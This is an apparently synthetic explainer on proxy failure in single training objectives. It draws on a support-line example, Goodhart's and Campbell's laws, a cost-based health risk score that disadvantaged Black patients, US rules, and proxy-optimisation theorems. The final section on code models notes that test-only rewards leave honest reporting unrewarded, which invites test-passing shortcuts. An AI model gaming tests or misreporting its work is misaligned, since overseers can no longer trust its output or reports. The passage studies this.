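# Reducing several goals to one training objective: proxy failure and the neglect of rare cases

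## From several goals to one number: the basic steps

An organisation that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually wants several things from it. A bank, for example, may want a lending model to predict defaults accurately and treat applicants from every district fairly. But training changes the system to improve a single number, called the training objective, which a computer can calculate for any version of the system. Engineers call this number a loss when lower is better, as with a count of errors, and a reward when higher is better.

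People make several decisions when they turn their goals into one number, and each decision can lose part of what they want. They may replace a goal with a quantity that is easier to measure, leave a goal out, weight it badly, or average the results over so many cases that the rare ones barely count. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, writes that most current approaches to AI optimise metrics, and warns that doing so unthinkingly can cause grave harm.

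### Why training needs one number

A model is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, a program runs the model on examples, computes the loss, and works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

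Suppose there are two scores, one for accuracy and one for speed, and raising a parameter improves accuracy but harms speed. The program cannot raise and lower the parameter at once, so it needs a rule for trading accuracy against speed. The usual rule is an exchange rate, which turns the two scores into one.

A more general argument applies to people and institutions as well as software. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone who must consistently pick the better of any two options needs to rank all the options. Consistency here includes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Ranked options can be numbered (1 for the worst, 2 for the next, and so on), so a consistent chooser behaves as if a single score lay behind the choices. John and colleagues add that the score may summarise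 a great deal of information, and that some goals do not fit this form, with collective decisions the classic exception. The argument also does not establish which score is right, or that an organisation's existing score can be trusted.

The organisation can still keep ten separate scores in its reports. It has to combine them only when an automatic process adjusts the model or picks a winner.

### The five steps on a support line

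The process has five steps: naming the goals, picking a measure for each, weighting the measures, averaging over cases, and optimising the resulting number. An invented example shows what these steps can leave out.

A company wants an AI model to answer its telephone support line. Of every 1,000 callers, 980 call in the ordinary way. The other 20 are deaf and use a relay service, in which an operator reads the caller's typed words aloud to the company and types its answers back. Relay calls therefore run long and contain silences while someone types. The company has two candidate models. Assume for now that it can tell perfectly whether a call solved the caller's problem.

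| Callers | Number | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 95% (931 calls) | 97% (950.6 calls) |
| Relay service | 20 | 90% (18 calls) | 20% (4 calls) |
| All | 1,000 | 94.9% (949 calls) | 95.46% (954.6 calls) |

On the bottom line B wins. It is also close to useless for deaf customers.

The trouble can start when managers name the goals. They write down that the line should solve problems and keep calls short, but not that every customer should be able to use it, perhaps because the human staff had always waited out the silences without being told to. A goal that is missing from the list gets a weight of zero. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a school whose score is 50% reading and 50% arithmetic, which leaves science, art and physical education at 0% each. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure of the missing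 goal, such as hours spent in art classes, can help a good deal because it removes some of the pressure to cut those classes altogether. The company could do something similar by counting relay calls that end within a minute.

Next, each goal on the list needs a measure. A computer cannot observe whether a problem is solved, so the company records whether the caller rings again within a week. That record is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people care about. It may work fairly well for ordinary callers, since a customer whose router is still broken will usually ring back. But a deaf customer may well give up after a long, fruitless relay call. If half of the 16 relay callers whom model B fails never ring again, the company will count 12 successes instead of the actual 4, and B's success rate with relay callers will appear to be 60%.

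The company then has to combine solved problems with short calls. Turning scores on several goals into one number goes by the name of scalarisation, and the most common method is a weighted sum. Say the model earns 1 point for a solved problem and loses 0.05 points for every minute on the line. An ordinary call that solves the problem in six minutes earns 0.70. A relay call that solves it in 25 minutes earns −0.25, while hanging up on the relay operator after one minute costs only 0.05. The reward is therefore higher for hanging up. No one at the company wanted this; someone chose 0.05 with six-minute calls in mind. (A better weight would help here, although researchers disagree about whether weighted sums can express everything an organisation may want.)

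The figures in the table come from averaging. Average performance is the score over all cases, with each kind of case weighted by how often it occurs. For model B that is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 20% = 95.46%. The relay callers are a subgroup, meaning a set of cases that share some feature, and make up 2% of the total. Switching from A to B raises the success rate by two percentage points among 980 ordinary callers, which is 19.6 more solved calls, and lowers it by 70 points among 20 relay callers, which is 14 fewer. B would have the higher average even if it solved no relay calls, with 95.06% against A's 94.9%. A would have the higher average only if each relay caller counted more than 1.4 times as much as an ordinary caller. An alternative measure is worst-group performance, the score on whichever subgroup a model handles worst. A is clearly better by this measure, with 90% against B's 20%.

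Another weakness of the average is that training computes it over recorded calls, but the company cares about future calls. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates the general problem by plotting the risk on the training data and the true risk as two curves, which reach their lowest points in different places. The gap between recorded and future results can be large for a small subgroup. With 20 relay calls on record, a single call changes the subgroup's success rate by five percentage points, so even an engineer who checks that rate gets an imprecise estimate.

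Once the company has built a score, optimisation changes the model to raise it. Imagine that training starts from model A and makes it answer a little sooner whenever a caller pauses. Ordinary callers like this and stay on the line, but the model now talks over relay operators, who pause to type. Each small change in this direction raises the average, so training keeps making such changes until the model becomes B, although nobody decided to stop serving deaf customers.

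This is also why the callers who lose out share a disability. Model B fails on long silences and the operator's voice, both of which come from the relay service, and people use that service because they are deaf. If B's failures were random, every customer would face a risk of about 4.5% per call, and a second attempt would probably work. Instead, a deaf customer who tries again meets the same obstacle. In 1,000 calls, relay callers account for 2 of A's 51 failures and 16 of B's roughly 45. A company that installs B applies the same rule to everybody but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The law on indirect discrimination addresses this pattern when the company has no adequate justification.

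### Earlier work on measures used as targets

Economists and social scientists ran into much of this decades ago, with people instead of models. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once the authorities start using it to steer the economy. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be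 a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying public programmes. In a paper from the 1970s, later reprinted in a journal, Campbell (2011) argues that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, but gives good examples. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that other people had committed. Soviet nail factories made only the largest nails when their targets were set by weight, and the smallest when their targets were set by number.

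Campbell's closest parallel to the support line is an employment office. When managers there rated staff by the number of people placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed the service, a tactic known as "creaming". A count of placements gives every jobseeker the same weight, however much work each one takes, so staff could improve their ratings by favoring easy cases, without falsifying anything. Campbell thought that using several imperfect indicators together would ease such problems, but noted doubts about this in a 1956 essay on performance measures.

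The standard reference in management research is Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples is a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publications. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that modern organisations, including ones Kerr criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that some conditions require them to reward one thing while hoping for another. This may well be right about employees, who can notice what their employer hopes for and act on it without a bonus. It is of little use in training a model, because anything the developer hopes for but leaves out of the objective has no effect on the parameters.

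The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out why rewarding one task harms another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides attention between several tasks, say the volume of output and its quality. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each thing it can measure:

wage = β + α₁ × (measured volume) + α₂ × (measured quality)

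In the central case, how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention the employee gives, not on how it is divided between volume and quality. If the employer has no measure of quality, α₂ is zero. Moving an hour from quality to volume then takes no extra effort and raises the expected wage for any positive α₁, so the employee gives quality no attention. If output without quality is worthless to the employer, the best contract sets α₁ to zero as well and pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom connect this to a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would sacrifice curiosity and creative thinking for the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and the model shows how a fixed wage could be the better choice. More generally, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for other activities that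 compete with it for the same person's time.

The fixed wage does not work in machine learning. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but a model trained on a constant objective stays the same because no change improves its score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is easier to apply. They suggest dividing the work so that one person handles the tasks that are easy to measure and another handles the rest. The company could likewise send relay calls to human staff, or to a second model with its own objective.

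*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies people who alter their own data, at some cost, to get a better result from a prediction model. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration, people shift each feature in proportion to the weight, or slope, that the model puts on it. Each shift moves the prediction by the slope times the shift, so the total distortion is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, penalises exactly that sum, which gives it a new justification as a defence against manipulation. However, standard penalties of this kind are inappropriate when the cost depends on the percentage change in a feature.

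In the support line example, neither the callers nor the engineers game anything, and the outcome is still bad. John and colleagues take this to be the general situation. They collect cases from government, business, AI, ecology and neuroscience, and argue that all of them share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their opening case, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 feared plague and paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Residents delivered tails by the thousand. Rats without tails appeared in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released the now worthless animals, which made the rat population surge.

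On this account, the pressure arises under two conditions: feedback must reward or select for the proxy, and the system must be complex enough that the proxy and the goal have partly separate causes. Some actions then raise both, some raise only the goal, and some raise only the proxy. Feedback favours whatever raises the proxy most easily, and in practice that is often an action that does nothing for the goal. For example, a company can reduce repeat calls by repairing a customer's fault, which helps the customer, or by wearing the customer out, which doesn't. Nobody has to intend the outcome, because in an evolving population or a model in training, variation and selection are enough to find the easiest way to raise the proxy.

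John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, including mild ones. In the narrower sense, which fits Hanoi, improving the proxy makes the real goal worse. They add that the pressure does not always cause failure. A proxy can hold up when it is causally tied to the goal, or when something else disciplines whoever set it, as when a firm that serves its customers badly loses them. They also hypothesize that greater complexity makes failure more likely, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing. Applied to the support line, the point about discipline suggests that the threat of losing customers protects rare groups less than others. If all 20 relay callers took their business elsewhere, the company would lose 2% of its callers and might never look into why.

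### Bad measures, conflicting goals and missing agreement

Organisations often need better measures, but these solve only some of the problems. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), the published successor to the 2018 paper, lists four causes of failure: data that are easy to collect but irrelevant, correlations that weaken at the extremes, incentives attached to something that does not cause the goal, and goals that are themselves unknown, incoherent or in conflict. The first three concern measurement. The fourth combines two situations that are better kept apart because they call for different remedies.

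A bad measure of a clear goal is the easiest problem to fix. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height and skill are correlated across the population, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest. A coach who selects on height alone has a clear goal but a poor proxy for it, and can improve the proxy by also testing speed and ball control. The record of repeat calls has the same kind of fault. The company knows what it means by a solved problem, and it could follow up a sample of relay calls by text message to ask whether the problem was solved.

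Clear goals can also conflict, even when they are measured precisely. The company wants short calls and full service for deaf customers, whose relay calls take longer. Better data would show how many more minutes each extra solved relay call takes, but someone would still have to decide how many to accept.

Sometimes people do not agree on a goal. Manheim gives the example of a committee whose members hold different values. If their aims are incompatible, there may be no measure that correlates positively with all of them, and a compromise measure that does not address the disagreement can create incentives that make no sense to anyone. Schools face a similar problem. People want them to prepare students for work, foster curiosity and form informed citizens, but seldom discuss which matters most and then fall back on grade averages. Manheim recommends structured discussion to reach a result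 that everyone can accept, even if nobody thinks it is the best one, and says that an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

The finance department might see the support line as a cost to cut, the sales department might see it as a way to keep customers, and the legal department might mainly want a record of complaints. An engineer could weight each department's favourite measure by one third and start training the same afternoon. The training would run without any error message, and the model would steadily improve on a score that none of the departments had asked for.

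## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American hospitals run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals have to choose whom to admit, and they rely heavily on commercial software that gives every patient a risk score. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

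*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The cause was the outcome the developer had chosen to predict. Outside researchers can rarely establish a cause like this because companies keep their algorithms secret, but this team had the inputs, the training objective, the scores and the patients' later medical records.

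### The programme and its score

Ideally, a hospital would admit the patients whom the programme would help most. Nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without the programme, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer must then choose a recorded outcome to stand for need, a decision known as label choice (a label is the outcome attached to each training example). This developer chose the total cost of the patient's care in the following year, so the goal had changed twice before training began, from benefit to need and then from need to cost.

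The model predicts that cost from the previous year's insurance claims, which list the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer excluded race. In the hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the software alerted their primary care doctor, who received some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

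Cost was a reasonable measure to try. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost summarises a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The programme was also partly meant to save money. The whole industry used cost too. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

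The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. For each patient and year, the researchers compared the score with the patient's health, which they first measured by counting active chronic illnesses.

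At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. The gap in blood sugar control alone was of a size that other studies link to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

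The researchers used a simulation to estimate how this affected admissions. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated such swaps until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is the most quoted number in the paper, but it is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as the share a well-designed score would produce. The simulation uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, and it only ever replaces White patients with Black patients. The models the researchers later trained give a more realistic idea of what a better score could do, and they still show a large effect.

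### Why equal accuracy on cost produced unequal treatment

A developer who checked this score for racial bias in the usual way would have found almost nothing. The usual check is calibration: among patients with the same score, do the two groups have the same average outcome? In symbols, with R for the score and C for the cost in the following year, the condition is

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

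where E stands for the average. The score came close to meeting it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The condition failed only when the researchers replaced cost with health.

Both results can hold because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less when the specific illnesses are also held constant. In a simplified example, every chronic illness adds $2,000 to a White patient's yearly cost, a Black patient with the same illnesses costs $1,800 less in total, and a model predicts next year's cost perfectly.

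- A White patient with four illnesses will cost $8,000, so the model predicts $8,000.
- A Black patient with four illnesses will cost $6,200, so the model predicts $6,200 and places this patient lower in the queue.
- To reach a prediction of $8,000, a Black patient needs 4.9 illnesses, because 4.9 × $2,000 − $1,800 = $8,000.

Among patients with a score of $8,000, the two groups cost the same, but the Black patients have 0.9 more illnesses. The number of extra illnesses a Black patient needs to get the same score is the difference in cost between equally sick patients in the two groups, divided by the cost of one illness. Greater accuracy cannot remove this difference in illness, because the model already predicts cost without error.

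Removing race from the inputs did not help either. A score based only on diagnoses would have been the same for equally sick patients, so it would have overestimated Black patients' costs. The real score did not overestimate them, so some of the other inputs must have reflected the difference in costs. The most likely is the previous year's costs.

More data would not have closed the gap. The developer later repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same kind of gap. White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one in the study's sample, but the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that this was not a problem because the sample reflected the data that exist.

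Obermeyer and colleagues point to two broad explanations from earlier research for why Black patients cost less. First, poorer patients find it harder to get care even with insurance, because of distance, transport, jobs or childcare, and race and income are correlated. Second, race can matter directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up noticeably more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

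A patient who never reaches a specialist generates no bill, so the model predicts a low cost. Similarly, the support line counted deaf callers who gave up as successes. In both cases poor service makes the proxy look better, so it understates the needs of the people who already receive the worst service.

The gap was also easy to miss, and an analyst who looked only at spending might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540 per year, and their average score was slightly higher. But they also had more active illnesses, 1.9 on average against 1.2.

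### Training on a different outcome

The researchers then tested how much the choice of label mattered. They trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race as an input, and changed only the outcome to predict. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. Among patients not used in training, they looked at the 3% with the highest predictions from each model.

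| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look fairly similar by the usual standards of accuracy, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The loss from switching is also modest. The model trained on chronic conditions captures 4.4 percentage points less of total cost than the cost model, but only half a point less of avoidable cost, the part these programmes can plausibly reduce. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on some other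 services, such as primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to doubt the total-cost label.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors who see only the patients that the software brings up can only partly correct it, although the enrolment figures also reflect administrative rules that the researchers could not observe.

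After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which the paper does not name. The developer confirmed on its national data that, at equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they retrained the model with the same inputs and procedure but a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

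This is an impressive result for such a small change, and it supports the paper's conclusion that label bias can be fixed without any new statistical technique. But the researchers measured improvement by the number of chronic conditions, which is presumably close to the health part of the new label, so we would expect a large improvement. The result also does not show whether more patients got better. The study covers only one algorithm at one hospital system. The developer's national data make it unlikely that the hospital was a special case, and the same reasoning should apply to other scores that predict cost, but the researchers did not measure the gap in any of those.

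A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) gives "documented diagnosis" as an example of a proxy for disease, and warns that a label may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of illness. Someone who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses as well as fewer bills. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, a model trained on diagnoses will still rank them too low, though by less than a model trained on cost. The blood tests in the 2019 study provide a partial check, but only for patients who had been tested.

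### When extra inputs make a score worse

The choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that when the label is a proxy, engineers cannot always rely on training to improve predictions with the useful inputs and ignore the rest. Engineers usually make that assumption when they give a model every input they have.

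Call the true outcome Y, for instance a patient's medical need, and suppose the model learns to predict a proxy such as cost. It already has some inputs, and an engineer considers adding another. Let D be the amount by which the new input changes the prediction for a given patient. If the model predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow, the theorem comes down to this:

change in squared error on Y = E[D²] − 2 × E[D × Y]

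The first term is never negative, and it grows with the size of the changes. The second term measures whether the predictions move in the same direction as the true outcome. When Y is itself the label, E[D × Y] equals E[D²], so the error falls by E[D²] and the usual advice is right. When the changes are unrelated to Y, the second term is zero and the error rises, and it rises further if the predictions move in the wrong direction.

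The example of the two patients with four illnesses shows the same thing without algebra. Suppose half of such patients cost $8,000 and half cost $6,200. A model given only their illnesses predicts $7,100 for everyone, which is wrong about cost but ranks equally sick people equally. If the model is also given last year's spending, it can tell the two groups apart and predict their costs exactly, but it then ranks one group above the other although their needs are the same. This is proxy failure in the narrow sense, because predicting the proxy better has made the result worse.

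Zanger-Tishler and colleagues develop the idea with an example from criminal justice, where courts want to know who will commit another crime but the data record only arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests therefore raises its estimate of that person's risk of offending when it should lower it. At least for inputs with a linear effect, the practical rule is to drop an input if its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs after accounting for the other inputs.

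They then tried this on the health-care case, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real patient records to protect privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. The larger one had 150 inputs, and the smaller one had 128, which covered current health but not past spending, age, sex or race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

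So a hospital that has no better label than cost can still improve its choices by removing inputs. But we can't tell from the experiment which of the 22 removed inputs caused the harm, because past spending and demographic details were removed together. The larger model also had access to race, which the commercial score did not.

The rule is also hard to apply because it depends on a correlation with the true outcome, which is usually unrecorded. For their criminal justice test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real data on 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate the crimes. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others. If a proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra information generally helps. Their most useful advice is probably to collect the true outcome for a small group of patients, even one too small for training,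 and use it to test which inputs belong in the model.

The 2019 remedy of using a label closer to need is still the more direct fix. But the retrained commercial model kept all its old inputs, and part of its new label was still cost, so some of those inputs may well continue to push high-cost patients up the ranking.

### Checking a label before building the model

Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias in a score that hospitals were already using. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels earlier, with a small sample.

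The method uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. The researchers take patients who share a label, such as "high cost", split them by race and train the autoencoder on samples of different sizes from each group. They use the fall in reconstruction error as the samples grow to estimate how much data it takes to learn what each group looks like. If the estimates differ, the label probably covers different kinds of patients in the two groups, as when high-cost Black patients are sicker than high-cost White patients. Developers should prefer the label with the smallest difference between the two estimates.

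In the cost-versus-need case, 1,024 patients were enough, about 3% of the available data. With total cost as the label, the difference between high-risk Black and White patients was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so the estimated amounts of data differed by a factor of about 1.4. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not significantly different from zero. Avoidable cost also showed a significant difference, which fits its middle position in the earlier comparison.

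The method therefore reached the right answer, but in a case where that answer was already known. Gulamali and colleagues also applied it to a national health survey in which no one had reported this bias before. There it favoured predicting death within five years over death within one year, although a difference between Black and White participants remained. The method can only compare labels that have been recorded and that someone thinks to propose. It also measures whether the selected patients resemble each other across groups, which is not quite the same as whether they need help. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed under all three labels, and the method cannot identify the cause of such differences.

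Adebamowo and colleagues rely on human review instead. They propose ten questions for ethics committees and journal editors, and a template for researchers to justify their choice of target, proxy and label. They cite the use of cost in place of need as a standard example of what can go wrong. To limit the workload, they would require a full review only for studies that make certain kinds of claims, such as those about fairness or clinical use. They support the proposal with argument and published cases, so it is hard to say how often such a review would change a label. Its advantage over a statistical test is that reviewers consider whether the outcome is an appropriate target. For the care programme, someone would have had to write down whether the purpose was to help the sickest patients or to save money.

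### US rules on clinical algorithms in 2026

American law covers scores like this one, but its protection against unintended racial effects weakened in 2026. The main provision, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI.

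HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to hospitals and insurers, explains that they have been barred since July 2024 from discriminating through the use of such tools. The letter adds that since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input.

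The additional duty fits some tools better than others. One of the letter's examples is an equation for kidney function that gave different results for Black and non-Black patients, which led to fewer referrals and transplant-list places for Black patients. The cost score did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so the duty would seem to apply to it. The letter leaves unclear whether a hospital would then have to look for racial gaps. One check that HHS suggests is whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race, which the cost score would pass because it contains no such measurement. Other suggestions, such as reading published research and auditing tools in use, would be more likely to catch the problem. HHS also mentions pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, and this may point to a broader reading of the duty.

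In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. These include the section on algorithms. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability.

A change to the rules under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, matters more for this case. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. HHS's regulations under it used to cover disparate impact, which is roughly what European law calls indirect discrimination. In July 2026 HHS removed those provisions with immediate effect, arguing that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the old rules encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid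 trouble. The Justice Department had already revised its own regulations, in line with a presidential order, quoted in the Federal Register (2025), to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The cost score closely fits what the old provisions covered. It was a neutral rule that did not use race as an input and showed no sign of discriminatory intent, yet it produced a large difference in who got help. Under Title VI, HHS would now have to show intent, though it can still use statistical disparities as part of the evidence. A hospital that kept such a score after learning of the gap might be in a weaker position than one that had never heard of it. Patients did not lose a right to sue. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue for disparate impact under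 Title VI, so enforcement already depended on the government.

The new rule covers only Title VI, so it does not settle how far Section 1557 still applies to unintended effects. *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, a Milbank Memorial Fund opinion piece from before the change, lists Section 1557 among the laws that adopted the disparate-impact model. An administration that wants to end disparate-impact liability wherever it can may read the section more narrowly.

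Responsibility also falls on the buyer of a score rather than its developer. HHS declined requests from some organisations to make the creators of algorithms liable under Section 1557, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. A hospital can therefore be responsible for a label that someone else chose. It might learn what that label was from a model card, a document describing how developers built and tested a product, which federal certification rules require for some clinical software. In December 2025 HHS proposed to abolish this requirement, as Pechette (2026) reports in *HTI-5*. California's Attorney General objected in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, citing the 2019 study as an example of the bias that such documents are supposed to help hospitals notice.

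## Code-writing models trained to pass tests

Software developers can run code against automated tests, short programs that check whether it gives the right results. Tests seem to be a better measure than cost, which the hospital score used as a poor substitute for medical need, but they cover only part of what developers want from a model that writes code. Other programmers must be able to understand and change the code later, and the model should say honestly what it has done. Training often leaves these goals out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the tests, readable code and honest reports have a weight of zero.

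### What happens to goals left out of the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out the fate of such goals in a simple mathematical model. They describe the state of the world as a list of L attributes that a person cares about. The true value U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, which they write as

C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0

where C also rises with every attribute, so that beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A machine receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and changes the world step by step to raise it.

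Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is short. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the process would not have settled.

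The theorem assumes that all the attributes draw on the same limited resources, which fits some programming goals better than others. Handling unusual inputs takes extra code and effort, so it competes with whatever the tests check. A clear variable name takes almost no extra effort, so training on tests should create little pressure to drop clear names. In the theorem's model, even a tiny saving of resources is eventually worth making, but real training usually stops well before that.

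Driving an attribute to its minimum is not always bad, because the gains elsewhere may be worth more. The second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the true value must fall. The first condition is that, for every level of true value, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If both hold, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to any given level, however low.

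Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. There are two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of x uses twice as much as the one before, so the true value is highest when x and y are equal. Both are then about 3.32, and the true value is 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead pushes y down to 0, where it still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the 20 units. That leaves 19 for x, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, and the true value is also 4.25.

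Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units, and the machine puts the other 4 units into x before it starts trading y away.

| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y reduced to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y reduced to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y at its minimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the true value rises a little and then falls. The last unit of y yields only 0.08 units of x.

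When the world starts at (2, 2), its true value is 4. It then passes through (4, 2), where the true value is 6, before the machine again ends at 4.25. Someone who compared only the start with the end would see a slight improvement, call this a success, and miss the drop from 6.

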